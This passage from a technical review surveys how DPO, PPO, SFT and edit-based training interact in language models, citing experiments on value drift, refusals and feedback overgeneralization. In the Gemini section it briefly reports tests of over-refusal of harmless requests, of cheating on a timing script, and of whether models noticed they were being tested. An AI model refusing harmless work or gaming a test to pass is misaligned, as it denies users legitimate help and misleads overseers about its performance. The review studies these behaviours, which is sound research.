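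The starting model mostly refused and the labels favoured refusing, yet the trained model often complied. This outcome doesn't fit the idea that one channel must prevail when two conflict. In the equivalent refund example, raters would compare two replies that both check the order first and pick the more polite one. Training on those pairs could make the assistant more likely to promise a refund before checking, although no rater approved of that.

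A fall in the probability of a preferred response can be correct. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that DPO, under idealized conditions, raises the probability of a response only if it wins more comparisons than the current model predicts. If a response wins 60% of its comparisons and the model's probabilities imply 70%, training should make it less likely. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) reaches the same conclusion. How much harm the fall does depends on which responses gain probability instead, and the harm is greatest where few answers are acceptable. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several earlier findings that DPO tends to make models worse at mathematics and reasoning, where only a few answers are correct.

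Displacement still occurs in recent experiments. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports it in a small Pythia model. *ACPO* (2026) describes a milder form in a model that handles images and text. The preferred response's implicit reward, which is β times the log of its probability relative to the reference model, rose early in training and then declined to about +2. The preferred response was therefore still more likely than at the start, but most of the margin of 27 came from the rejected response, whose reward fell to −25.

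### Fresh samples from the model

DPO usually trains on a fixed set of pairs, often written by other models. One remedy is to have the model write new responses as it learns, and have people or another model label them. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) explains why this can help. If the reference model rarely checks orders first, few of the pairs sampled from it include a reply that does. After one update, the model writes more such replies, so the next batch of pairs is more informative.

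They prove that the number of pairs needed to bring the error down to ε grows with log(1/ε) for a learner with fresh samples but, in the worst case, with 1/ε² for a learner limited to samples from the starting model. For an error of 0.01, those factors are 4.6 and 10,000. The proof assumes that the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, that each batch is large enough and that the policy has a simple mathematical form.

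But fresh samples don't change the target of training. In this analysis the loss still refers to the original reference model, so the odds formula still gives that target. With β = 1, the refund assistant would reach 43% sooner and stay there.

Engineers can move the target by replacing the reference model after each round with the model they have just trained. Each round then multiplies the odds again. With β = 1 and perfect training, the odds of checking first go from 0.25 to 0.75, then to 2.25 and 6.75, so two rounds have the same effect as one round at β = 0.5. Errors also accumulate. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) warns that if noisy preferences distort the model in one round, the distortion becomes part of the next round's reference and may grow.

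Fresh samples also don't suit every model. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, trained three models on either existing or fresh pairs, with the same automated judge labelling both. They then measured how often another model preferred the trained models' answers over a fixed set of reference answers, adjusting for length.

| Model | Before training | After existing pairs | After fresh pairs |
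|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6% | 27.7% | 34.0% |
| Zephyr-7B | 8.1% | 20.8% | 13.7% |
| Zephyr-7B, second round after existing pairs | 20.8% | 23.8% | 33.3% |
| Phi-2 | 5.8% | 6.0% | 4.2% |

Fresh pairs improved Llama-3 three times as much as existing pairs did. They improved Zephyr less than half as much in the first round, but four times as much in the second, after it had trained on existing pairs. Sun and colleagues conclude that a model first needs varied examples, and benefits from its own samples only when these are good enough. This fits the earlier point that preference training can reinforce little good behavior if the reference model almost never behaves well. The changes in Phi-2 are small, so the evidence for two distinct stages comes mainly from Zephyr, and the results come from only one benchmark.

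Fresh samples don't prevent displacement either. Llama-3 refused less often after training on pairs of its own samples. These pairs caused trouble because when a model usually refuses, both responses in a pair tend to be refusals.

### Other losses and better pairs

Yuan and colleagues' method, HyPO, treats the reference model as neutral when it favours the wrong answer, and leaves the loss unchanged for other pairs. This raises the weight from 0.12 to 0.73 in their example of premature satisfaction. It also changes the target. For the refund pair at β = 1, the reference odds of 1 to 4 drop out of the formula, and the ideal assistant checks first in 75% of replies, which matches the share of raters who prefer checking first.

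HyPO improved ranking modestly. With the same settings, Llama-3-8B ranked 55.9% of evaluation pairs correctly after DPO and 60.4% after HyPO. HyPO's answers beat DPO's in 55.9% of direct comparisons. The full method's gain on benchmarks was larger, averaging 8.9 points over DPO for two Llama-3 models, but almost half of that came from adding a better reference model and a stricter margin.

A better reference model isn't enough by itself. Yuan and colleagues tested one that had already been through preference training, and it still favoured the wrong answer in about 45% of pairs. SimPO, one of the methods that drop the reference model, beat DPO in all four of Yuan and colleagues' main comparisons, though they argue that dropping the reference model makes training less robust.

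These changes give the raters more power where they disagree with the demonstrations, which helps only if the raters are right. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that HyPO may amplify the error when a label is wrong and the reference model is right. If the 75% of raters in the refund example had preferred the replies only because they were longer, ordinary DPO's tendency not to reverse the preference learned from the transcripts would have been a safeguard.

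*Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) keeps the reference model but adds a penalty on the answer it would give by always choosing the most probable next token. The penalty applies only while the model ranks the rejected response above the preferred one. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL divergence with other measures of drift, chosen so that training is less likely to push the probabilities of both responses towards zero.

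Razin and colleagues preferred to filter the data. They devised a score for how similar the model's internal representations of the two responses are, and kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores. The refusal rate then rose instead of falling. Adding a supervised fine-tuning term, which directly rewards the preferred response, also prevented the fall but raised refusals less. Training on answers from a varied set of other models avoided the problem too. Filtering worked when they kept up to 15% of the pairs, but keeping more brought the problem back.

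Throwing away 85% or more of the data is a serious drawback, and *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) argues against it. Its method, MixDPO, keeps the difficult pairs and introduces examples in a planned order. On a general set of preferences, MixDPO did better than either filtering by Razin and colleagues' score or adding a fine-tuning term. Another published remedy, Cal-DPO, scored less than half as well as plain DPO. MixDPO's advantage over filtering needn't conflict with Razin and colleagues' result, which concerns refusals, where a shift to the opposite meaning is disastrous. MixDPO was tested on general helpfulness, where many different answers may be acceptable. Researchers also still disagree about the cause. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (September 2026) lists several proposed explanations, including similar pairs, the initial fine-tuning, limited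 capacity and the combined effect of several training examples.

### Ranking pairs and writing good replies

Nobody uses a chatbot to rank pairs of existing texts, so it is fair to question how much ranking accuracy matters. Chen and colleagues don't recommend it as a measure of quality, and they point out that a model could rank pairs very well and still write badly. They compared ranking accuracy with win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the model's answer to a baseline's. Early in training, the two rose together. Later, as the model moved further from its starting point, ranking accuracy kept rising while win rate fell. In that phase, training until more pairs flipped would have made the answers worse.

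*AMaPO* (2025) defends ranking accuracy as a way to track training that takes little compute, though it accepts that the real goal is answers people prefer. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) shows that a model can have both a lower DPO loss and a lower win rate than another, so the loss is no substitute.

Ranking accuracy can also mislead about which channel has prevailed. The refund calculation treats checking first and promising first as single replies, but each can be worded in many ways. Suppose the trained assistant checks first 90% of the time, in 900 equally likely wordings, and promises first 10% of the time, in 10 equally likely wordings. Each check-first wording then has a probability of 0.1%, and each promise-first wording 1%. The assistant therefore ranks every such pair wrongly, even though it follows the raters in 90% of its replies. To find out which channel prevailed,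 the company would have to sample replies and count how many check first.

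## Fine-tuning on one set of values and preference training on another

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, sampled replies from language models throughout training and recorded which side the replies took on contested subjects such as immigration and abortion. The models learned first from demonstrations that mostly stayed neutral or mostly took one side, and then from preference pairs. The stance from the demonstrations usually survived training on popular preference datasets, but when the two answers in each pair took opposite sides, fewer than 900 training steps were sometimes enough to overturn it, depending on the algorithm and the starting model.

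### Measuring a model's stance

The researchers took 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics, from a collection of prompts written by people in 75 countries. One question was whether "we should close the gates and stop immigration". Each model answered every question five times. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral, and the researchers averaged these probabilities for each topic. Two of the researchers checked 100 classifications by hand and agreed with 92%.

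The study measured how much each stance changed during a stage of training and how early in the stage that change was nearly complete. A change of 0.38 means the average probability of a stance rose by 38 percentage points.

Bhatia and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is crude because it treats economic and cultural objections to immigration as the same stance. It may also mislabel answers on some topics. In the later experiments, the "opposing" answers on family values defended the traditional family, which GPT-4o could reasonably classify as support for family values.

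### What the demonstrations changed

The researchers started from four base models, which had been pretrained on text but had not yet had any SFT: Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and Qwen 3 with 4 and 8 billion. They fine-tuned each on one of two datasets. WildChat contains real conversations between people and GPT-3.5, and 72.3% of its answers on the 11 topics are neutral. Alpaca contains machine-written answers to various tasks, and 67% of its answers on these topics are supportive.

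After SFT on WildChat, neutral answers became more common in all four models and on all 11 topics. In the smaller Llama model, the neutral stance rose by 0.38 on immigration and by 0.73 on abortion. Before SFT, the smaller Qwen model answered the question about closing the gates with a plain no and praised what immigrants contribute. Afterward, it began "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions or beliefs" and set out both sides.

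The change on immigration took no more than the first 9% of training, or about 64,000 examples. The real figure may be lower, because the researchers saved their first copy of the model at that point.

Fine-tuning the same Llama model on Alpaca instead raised support for immigration by 0.15 and the neutral stance by only 0.01. The model's stance therefore depended on which demonstrations it received. The changes were generally smaller with Alpaca, which has less than a fifth as many examples.

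### Preference pairs that agree about the subject

Bhatia and colleagues then trained the WildChat version of the smaller Llama model on preference pairs, using three algorithms: DPO, SimPO and PPO (proximal policy optimization), which is the standard algorithm for the reward stage of RLHF. The pairs came from UltraFeedback, a large general-purpose collection, or from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data.

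They report that preference training changed the model's values little or not at all. In most of the preference pairs, the preferred and rejected answers took nearly the same stance and often differed only in style or tone, so these pairs contained little evidence about which stance to take.

But "minimal" is too strong for some of the results. On climate change, SFT had raised the neutral stance by 0.25. Training on UltraFeedback then lowered it by 0.18 with PPO and by 0.24 with SimPO, which nearly reversed the increase. SFT had mainly replaced opposition to climate action with neutrality, and preference training replaced neutrality with support, so the model did not return to its original mix of answers. On abortion, no stance changed by more than 0.13.

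### Preference pairs that take opposite sides

To create a real conflict, the researchers selected 9,453 prompts related to the 11 topics and had another model write two answers to each, one supporting a position and one opposing it. They labelled the supporting answers as preferred in one version of the dataset and the opposing answers in the other. Since both versions contained the same texts, any difference between the models trained on them had to come from the labels or from chance.

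The table shows how much the preferred stance gained in the smaller Llama model after SFT on WildChat. The last row averages the paper's figures for all 11 topics.

| Topic | PPO, support preferred | DPO, support preferred | SimPO, support preferred | PPO, opposition preferred | DPO, opposition preferred | SimPO, opposition preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 0.00 | +0.53 | +0.15 | +0.08 | +0.46 | +0.02 |
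| Abortion | −0.01 | +0.84 | +0.43 | +0.01 | +0.90 | 0.00 |
| Death penalty | 0.00 | +0.30 | −0.01 | +0.14 | +0.81 | −0.01 |
| Climate action | +0.05 | +0.44 | +0.24 | +0.04 | +0.57 | +0.02 |
| Average of 11 topics | 0.00 | +0.42 | +0.17 | +0.05 | +0.49 | +0.01 |

PPO barely moved this model towards either support or opposition. SimPO moved it towards support on some topics but almost never towards opposition. DPO moved it a long way in both directions.

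Bhatia and colleagues conclude that DPO amplifies stances the model already holds and only partly shifts the others. Their example is immigration, where opposition rose but did not become the dominant stance. (The main text attaches the figure of 0.46 to support. The appendix shows that opposition rose by 0.46 and support fell by 0.06.)

Immigration is atypical of the Llama results. The probability of opposing abortion rose by 0.90, so the model ended up opposing it at least 90% of the time. By the same reasoning, opposition became the majority stance on 5 of the 11 topics. On average, DPO raised opposition slightly more than it raised support when each was the preferred stance, perhaps because support started higher and had less room to rise. The smaller Qwen model fits the paper's description better, with average gains of 0.44 for support and 0.23 for opposition.

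DPO mostly removed neutrality. When the labels favoured support for immigration, the neutral stance fell by 0.51 and opposition by only 0.02. The researchers had asked for answers that took a side, so the labels did not rank such answers above neutral ones. Even so, the model apparently learned to take a side as well as which side to take. A company that used such pairs only to change which side an assistant takes could also lose the neutrality it had taught with demonstrations.

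The reversal is clearer on climate action. When the labels favoured opposition, support fell by 0.40 and opposition rose by 0.57, so the increase in opposition did not come only from neutral answers.

### Why the algorithms gave different results

The researchers attribute PPO's small effect to its penalty for drifting from the reference model. When they varied the penalty's strength, β, smaller values allowed more drift, as the odds formula implies. But the penalty can't be the whole explanation. SimPO doesn't use a reference model, yet it also moved the model much less than DPO did. PPO also had a smaller β than DPO (0.05 versus 0.1), so with comparable rewards, it should have ended up further from the reference model if both had reached their ideal policies.

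The algorithms also had different learning rates, which control the size of each adjustment to the model. DPO's was 20 times as high as PPO's and SimPO's. The researchers took these settings from earlier work, where they had suited each algorithm, and equal learning rates wouldn't necessarily have made the comparison fair. Still, the table compares each algorithm under only one group of settings, and the results might not hold under others.

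PPO sometimes changed a model's values more than DPO did. After SFT on Alpaca, PPO with labels favouring opposition raised opposition to immigration by 0.37, compared with 0.26 for DPO. Averaged over all topics, the gains were 0.36 for PPO and 0.27 for DPO. The appendix prints identical changes for the Llama and Qwen models trained on Alpaca, so one table is probably a copying error, and it is unclear which model these figures describe. In either case, the figures are hard to reconcile with the claim that PPO largely preserves the values learned in SFT.

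One possible explanation is that PPO learns from answers the model writes itself. A model trained on WildChat writes mostly neutral answers, but the reward model had been fitted to pairs of answers that took sides, so its scores for neutral ones may have been close to random. A model trained on Alpaca takes sides more often, so more of its answers are of the kind the reward model was fitted to score. The researchers didn't test this explanation.

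The paper links a smaller β in DPO to less drift, on the grounds that the model then stays closer to the reference model. This is probably a slip, because in the standard formula a smaller β lets the model move further from the reference model, as the researchers also found with PPO. A smaller β could still reduce drift when training is limited, since β also scales the size of each DPO update, but the paper's reason would still be wrong.

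### Gemini with and without its later training

In *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026), Engels, Conmy, Chughtai and Nanda of Google DeepMind took versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been through pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text. They fine-tuned these on Gemini's own supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data and compared them with the released models, which had also been through reinforcement learning and other later stages.

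The tests covered several kinds of behaviour:

- decisions in ethical dilemmas, and whether the model noticed that it was in a test;
- refusals of harmless requests that look harmful, and unsafe answers to harmful ones;
- cheating on a programming task in which the model had to speed up a solution without editing the script that timed it;
- various behaviours in response to 50,000 anonymized prompts from users.

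The SFT-only and released models had very similar results. This surprised the researchers, who concluded that most safety-relevant properties in Gemini seem to come from pretraining and SFT together. They warn that the finding may not apply to other model families or to later versions of Gemini.

The study doesn't show that demonstrations overrode a conflicting reward, because it doesn't report what the later stages rewarded. If they mainly rewarded correct code and mathematics, they may have contained little that could change the model's safety behaviour. One commenter suggested that the company's reinforcement learning for safety might be weak. Another asked how much of the effect came from SFT and how much from pretraining, which the comparison can't separate.

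A third asked whether "SFT" included training on answers from a model that had been given special instructions. The source of the demonstrations matters because an earlier model that wrote them after its own reinforcement learning could pass on behaviour that began with a reward. In the comparison, that behaviour would look like an effect of SFT, though the demonstrations had only transmitted it.

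The researchers inferred that SFT is a good place to intervene, but Google DeepMind's follow-up, *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail*, reports that removing examples with an undesirable property from the SFT data often works surprisingly poorly. The post discusses seven possible reasons and examines three traits of SFT-only Gemini, including negative emotion and confusion about dates. So even if a trait comes from SFT, deleting the examples that display it may not remove it.

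SFT is also an uncertain way to make an existing model safer. *Beyond SFT* (2025) found that, in models trained to reason at length before they answer, the safety gains from SFT depended heavily on the dataset and often came with worse results on science and mathematics tests. It argues for using reinforcement learning instead. Gemini's SFT may have worked well because the data were good, in which case the result wouldn't extend to SFT in general.

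### Rewards that choose between demonstrated strategies

The evidence that rewards can override demonstrations comes mostly from tasks with correct answers. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with reinforcement learning on tasks including navigation from images. Models trained with reinforcement learning performed better when the rules or visual conditions differed from those in training. SFT appeared to make models memorize the rules from training. Reinforcement learning still needed SFT first, to stabilize the format of the model's answers.

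This result concerns new situations, whereas *Value Drifts* measures how a model answers questions on topics its training covered. The demonstrations and the reward also didn't conflict during training, since both favoured correct answers. Reinforcement learning produced behaviour that carried over better, which is different from reversing what the demonstrations taught.

Some of that advantage may come from the data. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) proposes narrowing the gap by filtering the SFT examples. It also cites work in which fairly small models trained on a stronger model's answers reasoned better than models trained with reinforcement learning.

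In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) controlled what the demonstrations contained. They invented a form of arithmetic with relabelled numbers, so that a small Qwen model couldn't rely on the mathematics it already knew. In half the problems, the model had to apply a series of operations to a number. In the other half, it had to find the starting number from the result. Working forwards suits the first kind of problem and working backwards suits the second, though either method can solve both.

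One set of demonstrations used only forward reasoning, another used only backward reasoning, and a third used one of the two, chosen at random for each problem. After supervised fine-tuning, the researchers trained each model with reinforcement learning on longer problems, rewarding only correct final answers.

| Demonstrations | Accuracy after SFT, 2–5 steps | Accuracy after reinforcement learning, 6–9 steps |
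|---|---|---|
| Forward only | about 80% | about 60% |
| Backward only | about 80% | about 50% |
| Either, at random | about 80% | at least 95% |

The model with mixed demonstrations learned to work forwards on the first kind of problem and backwards on the second. It couldn't have learned this from the demonstrations, which matched methods to problems at random. The other two models improved on the problems that suited their one method and made essentially no progress on the rest. Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no new method emerge during reinforcement learning.

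In this experiment, the model learned the available methods from the demonstrations and when to use each one from the reward. If the company's transcripts contain both prompt refunds and careful checks, a reward could similarly teach the assistant which orders need a check. The experiment used one small model and an artificial task, but the researchers repeated it starting from three SFT runs and found the same pattern each time.

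### Rewards for behaviour the model rarely produces

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) varied how often a model showed the desired behaviour, producing a particular film quotation, before reinforcement learning began. They used unmodified models, models that SFT had made more likely to produce the quotation, and models fine-tuned to avoid it. The reward was all or nothing, apart from a penalty for rambling. Each cell shows how often the model produced the quotation before and after reinforcement learning.

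| Model | SFT towards the quotation | Unmodified | Training against the quotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.8% → 100% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 28.8% → 99.6% | 3.5% → 99.9% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14.0% → 98.7% | 0.5% → 10.0% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 8.0% → 92.5% | 0.3% → 0.7% | 0% → 0% |

Training eventually succeeded when about one attempt in 28 (3.5%) earned the reward at the start. When only about one in 320 (0.3%) did, almost nothing changed. The largest model never produced the quotation unaided, so it had no rewarded attempts to learn from.

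Partial credit can overcome this problem. Clay and colleagues trained another Qwen model on a single mathematics competition problem that it initially solved 3.9% of the time. Rewarding only the correct answer raised the success rate to 10.2%, and also rewarding the intermediate steps raised it to 92.2%. Some solutions combined partial steps in ways that differed from the worked solution used for SFT. These results don't contradict those of Krishnamurthy and colleagues, who rewarded only final answers.

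But even with partial credit, the model that had been trained against the correct solution never reached the right answer, though it regained some of the intermediate steps and its average reward rose to about 0.6. This is an extreme case, because training a model to avoid a text is much harsher than ordinary SFT on other text.

Rewards can also damage what a model has learned, even when they convey no norm. When Clay and colleagues gave a fine-tuned OLMo model random rewards on 100 mathematics prompts, its score on a test of school mathematics fell from 86% to about 32%. Its scores on general knowledge and following instructions fell by only two or three points.

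### Order, amount, contrast or algorithm

Order is the hardest factor to judge, because SFT came before the preference or reward stage in all these comparisons. DPO turned a mostly neutral model against abortion, so the first stage doesn't always prevail. The last stage doesn't seem to either, or UltraFeedback should have changed the model's stances more than it did. A proper test would compare a model trained in the usual order with a copy trained on the preference pairs first and the neutral demonstrations second.

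The amount of training explains little of the difference between ordinary and opposing pairs. Three passes through UltraFeedback take about 5,700 steps, and three passes through the opposing pairs take fewer than 900. With DPO and the same starting model and learning rate, training on UltraFeedback reduced neutrality on abortion by 0.13, while training on the opposing pairs reduced it by about 0.85 whichever side the labels favoured.

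The contrast between answers is therefore the best-supported explanation, but the datasets also differ in subject matter. All the opposing pairs concerned the 11 topics, whereas UltraFeedback covers many subjects. Its effect may have been small partly because few of its prompts were about abortion. The researchers could separate the two explanations by keeping the 9,453 prompts and replacing each pair with two answers that take the same side and differ only in style.

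The algorithm matters partly because it determines whose answers the model learns from. *Enough Is as Good as a Feast* (Ren, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how far training moved a model's parameters on a mathematics task. The distance was 6.5 for ordinary SFT, 2.36 for SFT on the model's own answers after filtering, and 0.78 for reinforcement learning. Much of the gap between SFT and reinforcement learning disappeared when SFT used the model's own answers. These figures are only indirect evidence about values, because the study was about which models are easiest to merge, and a small change in parameters can still produce a large change in stance.

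They also give a reason why reinforcement learning changes a model less and less as it succeeds. The size of each update depends on the advantage, which is how much better or worse an answer scored than expected. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, any other answer earns 0, and the model is correct with probability *p*. The expected score is *p*, so correct answers have an advantage of 1 − *p* and the others −*p*. The average size of the advantage is

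$$p(1-p) + (1-p)p = 2p(1-p)$$

This is 0.5 when the model is right half the time and 0.02 when it is right 99% of the time. It is also tiny when the model hardly ever succeeds: about 0.006 at a success rate of 0.3%, which was roughly the starting rate of the smallest model in the film-quotation experiment. So a reward has most influence over behaviour that the model sometimes shows and sometimes doesn't. (Some algorithms rescale the advantage, which weakens this effect but doesn't remove it.)

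DPO trains on pairs of answers that researchers supply, so an answer can influence training even if the model would almost never write it. This may be why DPO taught a model trained on WildChat to oppose abortion when PPO didn't. The outcome also depended on the pairs, since DPO had much less effect with pairs from UltraFeedback.

Without information about the rewards, we can't tell from the Gemini comparison which of these explanations is right. If the later stages rarely rewarded one answer over another because it was safer, we would expect the SFT-only and released models to be similar, given the UltraFeedback result. To find out whether a reward could override Gemini's SFT, researchers would have to train the SFT-only model on rewards that favour a different answer to the same safety questions.

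## User edits and written corrections to language models

In the experiments on values, researchers prepared the demonstrations and the preference pairs separately. When somebody edits a model's draft, the edit provides both. It also provides a score, since a draft that needed little editing was presumably better than one that needed a lot. A model can learn different things from the same edit depending on which of these signals the developer chooses to train on.

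### Three signals in one deletion

Suppose a customer complains about an expensive sofa, and the refund assistant drafts this reply: "I'm sorry about the damaged sofa. We will refund you today. Please send us your order number." The supervisor deletes the second sentence.

SFT can use the edit as a demonstration, training the model to imitate the two remaining sentences. DPO can use it as a preference pair, with the shorter reply preferred and the original rejected. Both replies begin with the same sentence, whose probability cancels out of the loss, so DPO compares only what follows. The edit can also serve as a penalty equal to the fraction of words deleted, which is 5 out of 17, or 0.29.

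The share of words changed measures editing effort, which is a poor guide to importance. If the supervisor had left the promise in and rewritten the other two sentences in a more formal tone, that share could have reached 12 words out of 17, or 0.71. A model trained to minimise editing would then treat tone as more than twice as important as the promise.

The signals also differ when the supervisor changes nothing, as with the drafts on small orders. SFT trains the model to imitate the untouched draft, including its promise of a refund, and the cost is zero, the best possible score. Both signals therefore treat the draft as approved. DPO provides no training signal, because the two texts in its pair are identical.

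### What each signal can guarantee

In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) worked out how much a model can learn from each signal. In their setting, a developer trains a model on a log of drafts and edits, then deploys it for a limited number of rounds. The ideal policy π\* keeps the expected amount of editing low while staying close to the model that wrote the drafts, and β sets the balance between these two goals.

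The analysis needs an assumption about how users edit. Let *q*(*y*′ | *x*, *y*) be the probability that a user turns draft *y* into *y*′ in context *x*. Misra and colleagues assume that

$$\frac{q(y' \mid x, y)}{q(y \mid x, y')} = \frac{\pi^*(y' \mid x)}{\pi^*(y \mid x)}$$

If supervisors change a quick promise into a check 30% of the time and do the reverse 3% of the time, the ideal assistant checks ten times as often as it promises. This calculation assumes that edit rates reflect only what supervisors prefer, which is doubtful when some edits take more effort than others. Deleting a sentence is quicker than writing one, so hurried supervisors will shorten many replies and lengthen few, and the calculation will make short replies look ideal.

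Misra and colleagues also assume that the user has at least some probability *g* of turning any draft straight into the best reply, and that the model is flexible enough to represent the ideal policy. With unlimited data, SFT then learns to write what users write after editing. Its distance from the ideal is at most

$$(1-g) \times \text{the starting model's distance from the ideal}$$

where distance is the share of probability that one would have to move to turn one policy into the other. If the starting distance is 0.6 and *g* is 0.25, SFT can remain as far away as 0.45, however many edits it sees. If *g* is 0.9, the limit is 0.06.

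DPO has no such leftover error, because an edit only has to improve the draft, not correct it fully. The number of edits DPO needs depends on coverage, which is how well the logged texts distinguish between the policies the model might adopt. With poor coverage, DPO may need far more data than SFT.

To learn from edit cost, the developer fits a model that predicts how much editing a draft will need, then uses reinforcement learning to lower a deliberately pessimistic version of that prediction. The result for this method doesn't rely on the equation about users, but the method needs more data when the cost function is more complex or when the average of (π\*/π_ref)² over the starting model's drafts is larger. If the ideal assistant always gives one particular reply, this average is 5 when the starting model gives that reply 20% of the time, and 100 when it gives it 1% of the time.

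SFT suits users who edit thoroughly, and DPO suits users who make partial improvements, provided the log has good coverage. Learning from cost makes most sense when the cost is easy to predict and the starting model already writes good replies fairly often.

### Simulated editors

Misra and colleagues tested SFT and DPO on summaries and emails. They left out the reinforcement learning method because it was hard to implement. Llama 3.1 8B wrote the drafts, and Qwen 3 32B played the user. This user had hidden preferences that varied with the kind of source article, such as bullet points for one kind and questions and answers for another. A thorough editor enforced all the preferences for that kind of article, whereas a partial editor enforced a random selection each time. The logs contained 20,000 edits of summaries and 10,000 of emails.

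The researchers also combined the signals in two ways. The first added the SFT and DPO losses together during training. The second kept all three trained models, one trained on demonstrations, one on preferences and one on both, and chose among them during use. An algorithm tried each model once, then favoured the one whose drafts had needed the least editing, with a bonus for models it had rarely tried.

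The table shows the average amount of editing over 200 new tasks, as a share of the draft's length. It can exceed 1 because a user can add more words than the draft contained. The columns show which editor was in the training data. The editor in the test was always thorough. The second figure in each cell comes from a test in which Llama 3.3 70B replaced Qwen as the user.

| Method | Summaries, thorough | Summaries, partial | Emails, thorough | Emails, partial |
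|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 / 0.85 | 0.94 / 0.86 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.49 / 0.42 |
| SFT | 0.54 / 0.49 | 0.93 / 0.77 | 0.42 / 0.34 | 0.45 / 0.39 |
| DPO | 1.08 / 0.97 | 0.83 / 0.78 | 0.34 / 0.30 | 0.34 / 0.30 |
| Both losses together | 0.21 / 0.18 | 0.36 / 0.26 | 0.34 / 0.24 | 0.49 / 0.40 |
| Choice during use | 0.28 / 0.25 | 0.44 / 0.34 | 0.42 / 0.31 | 0.37 / 0.34 |

As the theory predicts, SFT did better after learning from thorough editors than from partial ones. With partial editors, DPO beat SFT in three of the four comparisons, and the two nearly tied in the fourth, on summaries with the second user. With thorough editors, SFT did better on summaries and DPO did better on emails. On summaries, DPO did worse than no training. The DPO-trained model tended to repeat itself until it reached its length limit, and the researchers had to trim the repetitions.

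On summaries, the ensemble outperformed methods that learn from one kind of feedback, but on emails, DPO alone did better than the ensemble in all four comparisons. The abstract states the first result without limiting it to summaries. The ensemble's advantage was that it never did very badly. Its largest shortfall from the best method was 0.159 with the first user and 0.086 with the second, compared with 0.161 and 0.096 for the combined loss. The differences between the ensemble and the combined loss are well within the variation between runs.

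The change of users was fairly mild. A new model did the editing, but it worked from the same kind of hidden preferences, so the test shows that the methods still work with a different editing style, but not what happens when new users want something else.

### Corrections in words

An edit shows what to change but not why. A written comment can give the reason, though many don't. *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three forms of feedback. A comment can evaluate what the assistant did ("Bad reply"), name a better action ("You should have checked the order"), or describe a feature of the situation ("Early promises on large orders are a problem"). Only the third form indicates which other situations the correction applies to.

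Sumers and colleagues had 104 pairs of people play a game in which a teacher guided a learner by chat after each round. Teachers gave evaluations in 63% of rounds, descriptions in 34% and suggestions of better actions in 6%. They mostly gave descriptions at first and switched to evaluations as the learners improved. A system that collects comments only once a model works well may therefore get many evaluations and few descriptions.

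Stephan and colleagues found that a model can apply feedback too broadly even when the feedback states its scope. Their 2024 remedy, C3PO, turns one sentence of feedback into training data. GPT-4 lists the kinds of prompt to which the feedback might apply, then writes in-scope and near-scope prompts. Out-of-scope prompts come from an existing collection.

The model answers each prompt the feedback applies to, then revises its answer to follow the feedback, and DPO trains it to prefer the revision. For all other prompts, an SFT term trains the model to keep giving its original answers. The researchers tested this on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with 100 pieces of feedback. The scores compare the model's behaviour before and after the feedback.

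| Method | Follows feedback where it applies | Changes behaviour where it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback in the prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Feedback in the prompt, with reasoning about scope | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| SFT on revised answers | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| DPO on original and revised answers | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| C3PO | 0.56 | 0.15 |

The abstract reports a 30% reduction in overgeneralization, but the averages in the table imply a 70% reduction, from 0.50 to 0.15. This reduction came with somewhat weaker adherence where the feedback did apply.

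In this comparison, SFT and DPO used the same revised answers, but DPO changed unrelated behaviour about twice as much. C3PO limited this spread by including examples where behaviour should stay the same. GPT-4 inferred which examples those were. If a supervisor wrote "Don't promise refunds", for instance, GPT-4 would have to infer whether that included small orders. GPT-4 also graded most of the results.

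### Why models still apply preferences too widely

Many assistants now store users' preferences and add them to later prompts, which recreates the problem. *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models stored preferences, such as for jokes, emojis or a nickname, and asked them to write to recipients such as tax officials and loan officers. GPT-5.2 applied 41% of the preferences it should have left out, and Gemini 3 Pro applied 86%. Newer models have since replaced both.

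A general instruction to apply only suitable preferences reduced the rate at which Gemini applied unsuitable ones to 13%, while its use of suitable preferences fell only from 89% to 85%. GPT-5.2's rate fell less, to 22%. Turning on step-by-step reasoning made the two model families tested apply more preferences, both suitable and unsuitable.

The models can often identify which preferences are unsuitable. In *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure*, Jang, Jun and Lee (2026) asked Gemma 4 31B only whether each preference applied, and it correctly rejected 99% of the unsuitable ones in the BenchPreS data. When Gemma wrote the replies, a judge scored them 9.4 out of 10 for how strongly they reflected those same preferences.

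Just telling the models in the prompt that an answer would have to follow made them more inclined to apply a preference, though they could still distinguish suitable preferences from unsuitable ones about as well as before. Subtracting a fixed amount from the score for "apply" reduced the errors and largely preserved the use of suitable preferences. Overgeneralization in these models is therefore mostly a bias towards acting on a preference, and more information about the preference's scope might not remove that bias.

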